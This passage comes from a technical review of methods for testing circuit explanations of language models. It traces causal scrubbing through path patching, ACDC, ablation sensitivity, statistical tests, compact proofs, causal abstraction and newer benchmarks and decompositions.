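- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head as well changes F noticeably.

The team added completeness because removing all the name movers unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, as backup heads took over. Faithfulness alone can't show whether a circuit includes such backups. A smaller circuit without them differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it looked more faithful than the team's actual candidate.

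When the team removed heads at random, or one class at a time, the smaller circuit proved incomplete and the 26-head circuit seemed complete. The team then searched for heads to remove, picking them one by one to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. For the 26-head circuit, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's full logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. As with the injury classifier, a deliberate search found failures that random tests had missed.

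These criteria test which heads matter, but not what information they carry. The team tested that with separate experiments on each class of head. For example, they calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, and found that name among its top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Causal scrubbing made such claims part of the test itself and used resampled values instead of averages. Wang and colleagues don't cite causal scrubbing, which their project helped to inspire.

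They also used the circuit to make the model err. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day." The model then scored the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John again instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough by itself to cause the errors. The team conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

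Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because success is easy to score and results can be compared with earlier work. But the task is now so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover its circuit may only be remembering it. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts from published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

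### Path patching

Wang's team found the circuit with a technique they called path patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to another with what it would have sent on a sentence with different names, then recalculated everything downstream. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (April 2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and two colleagues, all at Redwood, extended this to any set of routes through a network. They call the method a "simpler special case of causal scrubbing".

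Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total. The input x reaches the output by four routes and, as in causal scrubbing, each route gets its own copy:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

You test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s result by changing x₃ to another input and leaving the other copies unchanged. A causal scrubbing hypothesis can also specify what each part represents, and a single run may use dozens of inputs. Path patching needs only two inputs, because all the paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis receive the same second input.

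The score compares two changes in the output:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change when you swap the unimportant routes) ÷ (average change when you swap every route)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the size of the change on each example before averaging, so that gains on some examples don't cancel out losses on others. They also warn that even a poor hypothesis can score near 100 per cent when the model is very confident, as with the parenthesis checker. They suggest comparing the hypothesis with a guess based on how common each answer is.

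On this stricter measure, the simplest account of induction heads explained 28 per cent of what those heads contribute, and a revised account explained 73.5 per cent. Causal scrubbing had given the standard account 35 per cent, though on different text. The last improvement, one of the largest, came from looking at single words. In an article that mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival", the original model predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the text continued with "Jazz". The patched model was worse at repetition, so it did better on that word. It did worse on other repeated words, so the team suspected that one of the heads also has a cruder effect, making the model more likely to predict any word that has already appeared.

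Path patching has its own weakness, which the completeness test was meant to address. Suppose the majority output of several identical components determines a model's answer. A hypothesis that includes just enough of them to form a majority will fully explain the answer, even though it omits the rest.

### False hypotheses with perfect scores

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, March 2023) was the most detailed criticism of causal scrubbing. Redwood supported the team with its software, training materials and computing resources, and three of its researchers gave feedback. The team wrote small programs whose workings they knew, so they could check whether true explanations scored better than false ones.

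More accurate hypotheses often produced less error. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the team tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct one produced no error, and the error grew as the hypotheses got more of the steps wrong.

Another program exposed a serious fault. It receives a list of numbers and should output their sum. The last number is always 1 or −1, with equal probability. The program adds the numbers correctly but then adds 2, so it is always wrong by 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, which means that you may replace that number at random while the correct answer stays the same:

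- Half the time the new number equals the old one, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1. The program's answer falls by 2, which happens to correct its mistake, so the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1. The answer rises by 2, and the error is 4.

The average error is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2, as before. Shuffling gives an error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 100 per cent, although it is false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this cancellation and warns that it is more likely when a model performs badly, because random swaps can then more easily improve its answers by luck.

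The simplest fix is to look at each input separately. In this example the error changes by 2 in half of all cases, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong. Redwood's researchers said they had already begun to do this. A commenter proposed comparing the original and scrubbed outputs directly, but a defender of using averages replied that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise. That objection is reasonable if you only want to know why a model does well on average, but less so if you care about rare failures, as Redwood did.

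Shlegeris suggested a different repair, choosing whichever permitted swaps make the hypothesis look worst. He thought this was the same as letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis, as the original report had proposed. Another commenter pointed out that an opponent could do more by always inserting the single worst value. In the example above, however the opponent refines the hypothesis, the inserted number is still 1 exactly as often as the original was, so the average error stays at 2. If the opponent may insert 1 every time, the error rises to 3 and the score falls to 75 per cent. The critics agreed that testing the worst case would handle their main examples, but thought it might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

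Scheurer's team also showed how easily a vague hypothesis can mislead. One of their programs checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. For positive numbers, this is the same as checking whether x₀ is greater than x₁, so the hypothesis that the program compares the numbers directly gets a perfect score. But the two calculations disagree when x₀ is 2 and x₁ is −1. The team concluded that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

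Writing a full hypothesis also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to figure out what each part of the network represents. In a later comment on Redwood Research's causal scrubbing post, one of its authors said nobody had ever produced a faithful explanation of anything but a toy model. The author therefore no longer thought measures of faithfulness mattered much, and recommended judging techniques by whether they help with practical tasks. The author was glad of causal scrubbing mainly because it had contributed to the team's decision to stop.

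### Letting an algorithm find the circuit

Other researchers kept the tests and tried to automate the search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). According to the paper, causal scrubbing inspired the algorithm. Redwood supported the project, Arthur Conmy had worked on the name circuit, and his coauthor Adrià Garriga-Alonso had worked on causal scrubbing.

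ACDC works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses prompts that produce the behaviour, similar "corrupted" prompts that do not, and a threshold τ.
2. The algorithm starts with the whole network G as its candidate circuit H, and begins at the output.
3. It takes one connection into the current component and replaces the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
4. It calculates how much further this moves the output from that of the full model: D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H). D is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ.
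5. If the increase is below τ, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it keeps it.
6. It repeats this for every other connection, working back to the input.

Each removal tests a small causal scrubbing hypothesis, that the removed connection doesn't matter. Each test takes little compute because the hypothesis doesn't specify what the remaining connections carry.

The best-known result comes from prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. People had already identified all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. But Conmy and colleagues count 262 connections in that circuit, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. On the name task, one run took eight minutes and found nine heads, all among the 26.

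To measure recovery more generally, the team varied τ and checked how well ACDC separated connections inside the known circuit from those outside it. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random choices would score about 0.5. The table shows how much the results depended on the settings. In the "Docstring" task, a small model fills in the next variable name in documentation for computer code.

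| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task's own measure, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater number | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Choosing the name | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

With the settings in the first column, ACDC beat two older methods on all three tasks, but with other settings it did no better than chance. It also tended to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer, and it couldn't handle backup components. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour, the algorithm removes the first without harm and keeps only the second. Conmy's team also acknowledged that the people who had found the reference circuits by hand had probably missed some connections and included unnecessary ones.

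Faster methods soon overtook ACDC. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once, instead of replacing thousands of values in turn. This takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). Conmy also co-wrote the paper that applied attribution patching to individual connections. Later researchers refined the gradients to find more faithful circuits.

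### Scores that depend on the ablation

By 2024, the 87 per cent score for the name circuit had become a standard figure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) asked how much of the score was due to the circuit and how much to Redwood's method of measuring it. None of the three was at Redwood, though they thank Garriga-Alonso and Lawrence Chan, who both co-wrote the causal scrubbing report. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

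Miller's team then retested the name circuit. Redwood had replaced whole heads, used average values, and treated each head separately at each position in the sentence. When Miller's team replaced connections instead of heads, the score rose substantially. It fell when they used resampled values instead of averages, and again when they ignored positions. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100 per cent and others below 0. The version that best matched Redwood's description of the circuit used specific connections at specific positions. Its median score was well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

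The circuit's score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.4. If you average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 1.7 ÷ 2.05, or 83 per cent. If you calculate a percentage for each prompt, you get 75 and 400, which average 237.5 per cent. Redwood had averaged first, which gave lower scores on the real data too, but also hid a wide spread. On a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent, so its average score was a poor guide to its performance on any particular sentence.

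Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because each one tests the circuit on a different task. If you replace values with zeros, the circuit has to include the parts of GPT-2 that determine that a name should come next. Averages from similar sentences preserve that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that pick the right name.

This also explains some of ACDC's failures. Conmy's team had tested it on tiny networks that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits should have been known. In one network, a connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input, so swapping in values from another input changed nothing, while setting the values to zero destroyed the information. The team's list of correct connections assumed zeros, but its main tests used swaps. Once Miller's team made the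 two match, ACDC and both rival methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

Resampling doesn't free causal scrubbing from this difficulty. If every sentence in a dataset calls for a name, no swap can remove the information that a name is needed, so what the explanation has to cover still depends on the dataset. Miller's team called causal scrubbing rigorous but left it out of their experiments because the number of routes makes it "often intractable in practice". By then, most researchers had settled for the narrower question of whether a given route matters, which they could test with path patching.

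### Testing circuits against chance

A score of 87 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing what a bad circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replaced such scores with statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Most of the team worked at Columbia University, but Garriga-Alonso was again a co-author. The paper cites causal scrubbing and earlier work on causal abstraction as two similar frameworks for measuring faithfulness.

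The first three tests were demanding. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to each outperform the other on 40 to 60 percent of inputs. Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's. Minimality requires that removing any connection in the circuit has a larger effect than removing one the researchers had added at random. The table gives the results for six circuits.

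| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Unclear |
| Choosing the name | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater number | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text reports a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections were significant.

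No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. The name circuit came closest, beating the full model on 24 per cent of inputs, while the induction circuit did so on only 3 per cent. But the test measures only how often a circuit beats the full model, not by how much. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail, while one that was far better on half of them and far worse on the rest would pass. This is another form of the cancellation problem. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because the researchers found only that there was no significant difference and did not study how often the tests fail to detect real ones.

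Easier tests showed that the circuits were not arbitrary. The name and greater-number circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Both were larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections and half of the greater-number circuit's with little effect.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's finding that every head in the name circuit matters, because the two teams tested different things. Wang's team could remove other heads before testing a head, which shows whether it matters as a backup, while Shi's team removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. Wang's team also identified the circuit's heads but didn't fully list its connections. Shi's team took their set-up from ACDC, whose version of the circuit links every head in one group to every head in the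 next, so some of the surplus connections may have come from that reconstruction.

### Explanations as proofs

All these methods test only a sample of inputs and swaps, so they can miss a case that would refute an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Chan, from the causal scrubbing team, was the last author.

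The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to.

A proof here is a calculation on the model's weights, together with an argument that its result b can never exceed the true accuracy:

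b ≤ average accuracy over all inputs

You can always prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them, but this requires no understanding of how it works and is impossible for larger models. A good explanation of the model allows a shorter proof. For example, the order of the numbers hardly affects these models, so the researchers could check only simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, and assume the least favourable order each time.

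The researchers call this a "pessimal ablation". Causal scrubbing gives the unexplained parts of a network random values, while a proof has to assume the values that would do the most damage. The table gives average results for some of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
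| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder error bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

Turning an explanation into a proof deals with two weaknesses of causal scrubbing. First, a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it only makes the proof weak or long, not invalid. In the program that adds 2, someone who claimed that the last number was irrelevant would have to assume the worst value for it, and could guarantee only an average error of at most 3. Second, vague explanations lose their advantage. The hypothesis that a model gives the right answer scores 100 per cent in causal scrubbing, but proving it requires checking every input.

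The drawback is that small errors add up. Real networks contain much faint activity with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to assume that all of it combines in the most harmful way. In Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs, this assumption greatly weakened the guarantee, and some strategies guaranteed almost nothing, even though the models hardly ever made a mistake. A weak guarantee could therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the assumptions are too pessimistic. The problem is likely to be worse in networks with many layers, because errors pass from one layer to the next.

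*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025 and credits compact proofs with rewarding both accuracy and simplicity. But compact proofs only evaluate explanations, which researchers still have to find by other means. For models much larger than these, nobody had an explanation precise enough to use.

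## Circuit evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody could write compact proofs for large models, so most researchers kept testing explanations by swapping activations. Many of them now describe these tests in terms of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one at a higher level. Its main experiment is older than causal scrubbing.

### Interchange interventions

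Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and others introduced the interchange intervention in papers from 2020 and 2021. You run a network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with their values on another input, the source. You then make the corresponding change in the algorithm you think the network follows. If you are right, the network and the algorithm will give the same answer, even when it differs from the normal answer to the base input.

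Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the full theory in *Causal Abstraction* and illustrate it with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each object is a 0 or a 1 and that a network calculates:

u = |x₁ − x₂| and v = |x₃ − x₄|

output = |u − v| − 0.99 × (u + v)

The network answers "yes" if the output is 0 or less. The proposed algorithm checks whether each of the two pairs matches and compares the results. If this describes the network correctly, u carries the result for the first pair and v the result for the second.

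With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base, u is 0 and v is 1, so the output is 0.01 and the answer is "no". With (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, the second pair matches, so v is 0. Copying this 0 into the base run changes the output to 0, and the network answers "yes". The corresponding change in the algorithm is to treat the second pair as matching. Both pairs then match, so the algorithm also answers "yes".

The formal definition requires this agreement for every permitted intervention. Each variable in the algorithm A gets its own group of neurons in the network N. A function τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. A is an abstraction of N if, for every permitted intervention i:

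τ( N under i ) = A under ω(i)

If a network fits an algorithm perfectly, you get the same result whether you intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. Trained networks rarely fit perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A trained network may also spread a result such as v over many neurons that have other jobs. Geiger's group therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations and swaps values along the new axes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons in a network trained on the pairs task, but could match it after a rotation.

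### Where causal scrubbing fits

Geiger and colleagues classify causal scrubbing as an ablation method that tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. Like an interchange intervention, it starts with a simple model and a mapping to the network. But causal scrubbing uses the simple model only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervenes on that model.

In the example, causal scrubbing would replace v only with its value on another input whose second pair also differs, and the answer should stay the same if the hypothesis is correct. An interchange intervention can use the value from an input whose second pair matches, and the answer should then change, so it directly tests whether v has the effect specified in the algorithm. Causal scrubbing also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, which an ordinary interchange intervention leaves unchanged.

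The classification makes causal scrubbing look less ambitious than Redwood intended. In the theory, a scrubbing experiment compares the network with a model that has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the network has been scrubbed. The concepts in Redwood's interpretation determine which swaps the experiment makes, but they don't appear in that model.

The two groups probably arrived at their tests separately. The Stanford researchers published theirs first, so they can't have got the idea from causal scrubbing. Redwood could have read the Stanford papers, but in its report it traces the method to its own work on GPT-2 and to ARC, and a reader, not Redwood, pointed out the similarity. Geiger and colleagues submitted their theory paper in January 2023, a month after Redwood published. The final version includes causal scrubbing among the many methods the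 theory can describe.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly restrictive way to translate activations, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible translation is allowed, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves that task.

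The two most important assumptions are that every input leaves a different pattern of activations in each layer and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some pattern that produces it. A translation of unlimited complexity can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the base and source inputs from their patterns and pair each combination with a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

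The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the pairs task, a flexible translation reached over 80 per cent accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. Sutter's team also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on Redwood's task of choosing between two names. The proposed algorithm, which tracks the order in which the names appear, perfectly matched untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't choose the right name, so the translation must have supplied that ability.

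The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a translation from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the translation in their proof as extreme overfitting. But they did measure accuracy on examples held back from training, so the learned translations were more than memorised answers. For another pairs-task algorithm, which copies the first object, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent even with the flexible translation. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the translation still being too simple.

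The obvious reply is to restrict the translations. Under the definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. The paper argues that the choice of class should depend on what we want from an explanation, and that a network represents something only if it uses that information to perform the task. This rules out the lookup table in principle, but researchers still have to choose the class. Most choose linear translations, and so assume that networks store concepts as directions. Sutter's team call this a dilemma because they see strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

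Linear translations can also mislead. In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) described what they call a parasite feature in *Parasite Features*. The following is a simplified version of their example. One direction g in a model's activations records the subject's gender, as −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, but nothing later in the model uses it. Another direction n, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". Now describe the same activations by the sum g + n and the difference n − g, which amounts to a rotation by 45 degrees:

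- For "The man", the sum is −3 and the difference is 1.
- For "The woman", the sum is 1 and the difference is −3.
- If you copy the woman's sum into the man's run, both numbers are 1. This makes n = (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1, so the model writes "The man are".

Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender. The team found such features in real models, in a grammar task and two-digit addition, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

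In a related dispute in 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can work through parts of a network that are dormant in normal use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such parts is not a fault in itself. That reply is less convincing here, because the direction that changes the verb is active in normal use and the swap connects it to an unrelated concept.

Causal scrubbing would catch the false claim about gender if the dataset included plural subjects. The hypothesis that only gender matters allows the activations for "The man" to be replaced with those for "The men", which would make the verb wrong. Causal scrubbing is a limited kind of ablation under the newer theory, but it can find errors that an interchange intervention misses.

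### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* so that researchers could compare methods on the same models, tasks and swaps. One half of the benchmark comes from causal abstraction, and the other scores circuits, the subject of the 2024 disputes over faithfulness. The benchmark fixes the replacement input for every example, because the choice of replacement largely determines what a circuit has to do.

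The benchmark measures the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as:

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) ÷ ( m(N) − m(∅) )

Here m is the difference between the model's score for the original answer and its score for the answer to the replacement input, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit that does as well as the full network scores 1. Redwood's "loss recovered" metric has the same form, but Mueller's team took the formula from research on sparse feature circuits. Measuring a result against a floor and a ceiling is also so common that the resemblance is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

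A circuit can score well simply by being large, so the benchmark asks each method for ten circuits, containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections. It then calculates two scores, where C_k is the circuit containing a share k of the connections:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher if the circuits perform the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 if circuits of every size behave exactly like the model. Suppose f is 1.2 for the smaller half of the sizes and 0.8 for the larger half. CPR is then 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model, but CMD is 0.2 because errors above and below 1 don't cancel out.

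The table gives the CMD of several methods on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The last three tasks are multiple-choice questions, first about the colour of an object stated in the prompt and then about school science.

| Method | Choosing the name | Arithmetic | Colours | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
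| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with improved gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The version with improved gradients did best on average across all models. Methods that selected connections did far better than methods that selected whole components. But a CMD near 0 doesn't mean that a method found a small circuit that explains the behaviour. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the connections make up less than 1 per cent of the range of circuit sizes, so a method could fail completely at those sizes and its CMD would rise by only about 0.01. The circuits that people have understood are often that small. ACDC's circuit for choosing a greater number, for example, had about 0.2 per cent of GPT-2's connections.

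Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at separating the circuit's connections from the others, where 1 is perfect, and random choices scored 0.44. Replacing each connection in turn and measuring the exact effect scored only 0.28. This might be partly because that method is slow and was run on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can't measure the effect of changing several together.

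The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods locate the variables of a proposed algorithm inside a model, measured by interchange intervention accuracy. On easy science questions, the best methods located the variable for the position of the right answer with up to 88 per cent accuracy, and the variable for the answer itself with up to 100 per cent. Accuracy was much lower for addition, where the proposed algorithm carries a 1 when the units digits add up to 10 or more. The best accuracy for the carried digit was 65 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 44 per cent in the smaller Gemma 2. A low score may mean that the method missed the variable or that the model adds in some other way.

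An open competition later in 2025 improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects produced better circuits. Non-linear methods brought substantial gains in locating variables, but those gains are harder to interpret because Sutter's experiments had shown that a flexible enough translation can find an algorithm in an untrained network. The benchmark's private test set offers some protection against memorising, since its version of the name task uses names absent from the public data, but it does not protect against a translation that performs part of the computation itself.

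### Features and attribution graphs

Attention heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers now build circuits from features instead. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list. One feature might be active mainly on plural nouns. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which connect these features. They checked faithfulness with the formula that Mueller's team adopted, which measures how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit is left intact.

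In the benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables. This is evidence against using them for that purpose, but the benchmark did not score complete sparse feature circuits. The rewritten activation also never quite equals the original, so a circuit can be faithful to the rewritten model while missing something the real model does.

Anthropic addresses this difficulty openly in its attribution graphs. It trains a replacement for parts of the model, built from features that are easier to interpret, and graphs how strongly each feature influenced others on a particular prompt. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features. The completeness score is the share of direct influence on the graph's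 nodes that comes from features or input words rather than error terms. Anthropic also changes features in the original model and checks whether its later features and answer change as the graph predicts.

The two scores show how much the features leave out, but even a graph with perfect scores would be an incomplete explanation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that a full explanation should let you calculate the output. An attribution graph doesn't, because it shows how much one feature influenced another but not the function that connects them. The researchers make the same criticism of their own graphs.

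### Splitting up the weights

Goodfire's alternative is to divide the network's weights instead of its activations. The method grew out of Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which replaces each weight matrix W with a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output. For every input, a second network predicts the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply the piece by a random number:

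m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is random between 0 and 1

A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount. Training rewards the system for keeping the model's output the same and for rating as many pieces as possible unimportant. If a piece really is unimportant for an input, removing any amount of it, alone or along with other unimportant pieces, should not change the output.

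The researchers require testing every combination of pieces because the effects of two pieces can cancel out, as they did for the omitted parts in Redwood's induction example. If a test only removed both pieces together, they would wrongly appear unimportant.

The 2025 version worked on toy models. In 2026, Goodfire applied a new version to a 67-million-parameter language model and added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. About 10,000 pieces were in use, but only about 205 mattered for a typical token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when the researchers removed the unimportant pieces in different ways. The last column gives the share of the original training needed to produce an equally good model.

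| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

At a loss of 2.84, the model gave the right next token about 12 per cent less probability than the original did, as a geometric average. A model only about a quarter of the way through its training would do equally well. The explanation looks more complete on the first measure than on the second, so the choice of scale matters a great deal, as it did with Redwood's parenthesis checker.

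The adversary exposed larger gaps, finding removals that changed the model's predictions by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320 steps, on the measure of difference that ACDC uses. Some supposedly unimportant pieces therefore mattered a great deal when removed in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but not complete robustness, because an adversary can add up faint noise that has no practical role. Gross's team had encountered the same noise when they tried to turn explanations into proofs.

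*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* cites causal scrubbing only as one of several methods that fix in advance which parts of a network to intervene on. It presents its own method as a way to find causal mediators, the internal parts through which an input affects an output. Redwood's work may have influenced the method through Stefan Heimersheim, who knew that work from co-writing the ACDC paper. The paper thanks him for first suggesting that the team train on random ablations, which the team had previously used only as a check. His suggestion may not have come from Redwood's work, though, and shrinking weights at random is quite different from replacing activations with those from another input. The 2026 paper's discussion of related work does not name causal scrubbing.

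### How much current explanations capture

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, says that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. This range is a rough guide at best, because such figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. It also covers only behaviours that researchers have chosen to study. Greenblatt complained that they choose behaviours that look easy, and then divide the model up in ways that highlight what they can understand.

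The benchmark gives some support to the first part of this complaint. Mueller's team included the name and arithmetic tasks because others had studied them extensively, and the multiple-choice tasks because few or none had. In Llama 3.1, the best methods came within 0.01 of the full model on the familiar tasks, but no closer than 0.18 on the hard science questions. The model answered 79 per cent of the hard science questions correctly and 71 per cent of the name prompts, so its ability doesn't explain the gap. The science questions may involve more of the network, which would make the model's behaviour on them harder to explain, as Greenblatt would have expected.

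Goodfire's results are a better test of the complaint as a whole, because they cover every weight matrix in a model's four layers and score the model on ordinary text. They leave out only the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions, though these hold more than half of this small model's weights. With only the important pieces, the model performs as if it had received 8 to 12 per cent of its training, depending on how the researchers select them. When researchers at OpenAI earlier replaced the activations in a single layer of GPT-4 with 16 million features, the model performed as if it had received 10 per cent of its training. Both figures measure how well the pieces reproduce the model, not how well people understand it. People have traced only a few behaviours through Goodfire's pieces, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". Bushnaq's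 team also edited how the model writes emoticons, but they describe that experiment as "cherry picked", because few pieces seemed to be involved.

None of these numbers is directly comparable with the 35 per cent that Redwood measured for the standard account of induction heads. But again, explanations do well on narrow behaviours and much worse when they have to account for everything a model does with ordinary text.

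### What became of causal scrubbing

Researchers in 2026 still refer to causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names it and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) all cite it, and the first two also cite Geiger's early work. These citations alone do not show that anyone ran the procedure.

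It is unclear whether anyone still runs causal scrubbing as Redwood designed it. The full procedure is laborious and slow, and researchers have easier options. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and test explanations of circuits. The agents' instructions suggest experiments such as activation patching, mean ablation and interchange interventions, but do not mention causal scrubbing.

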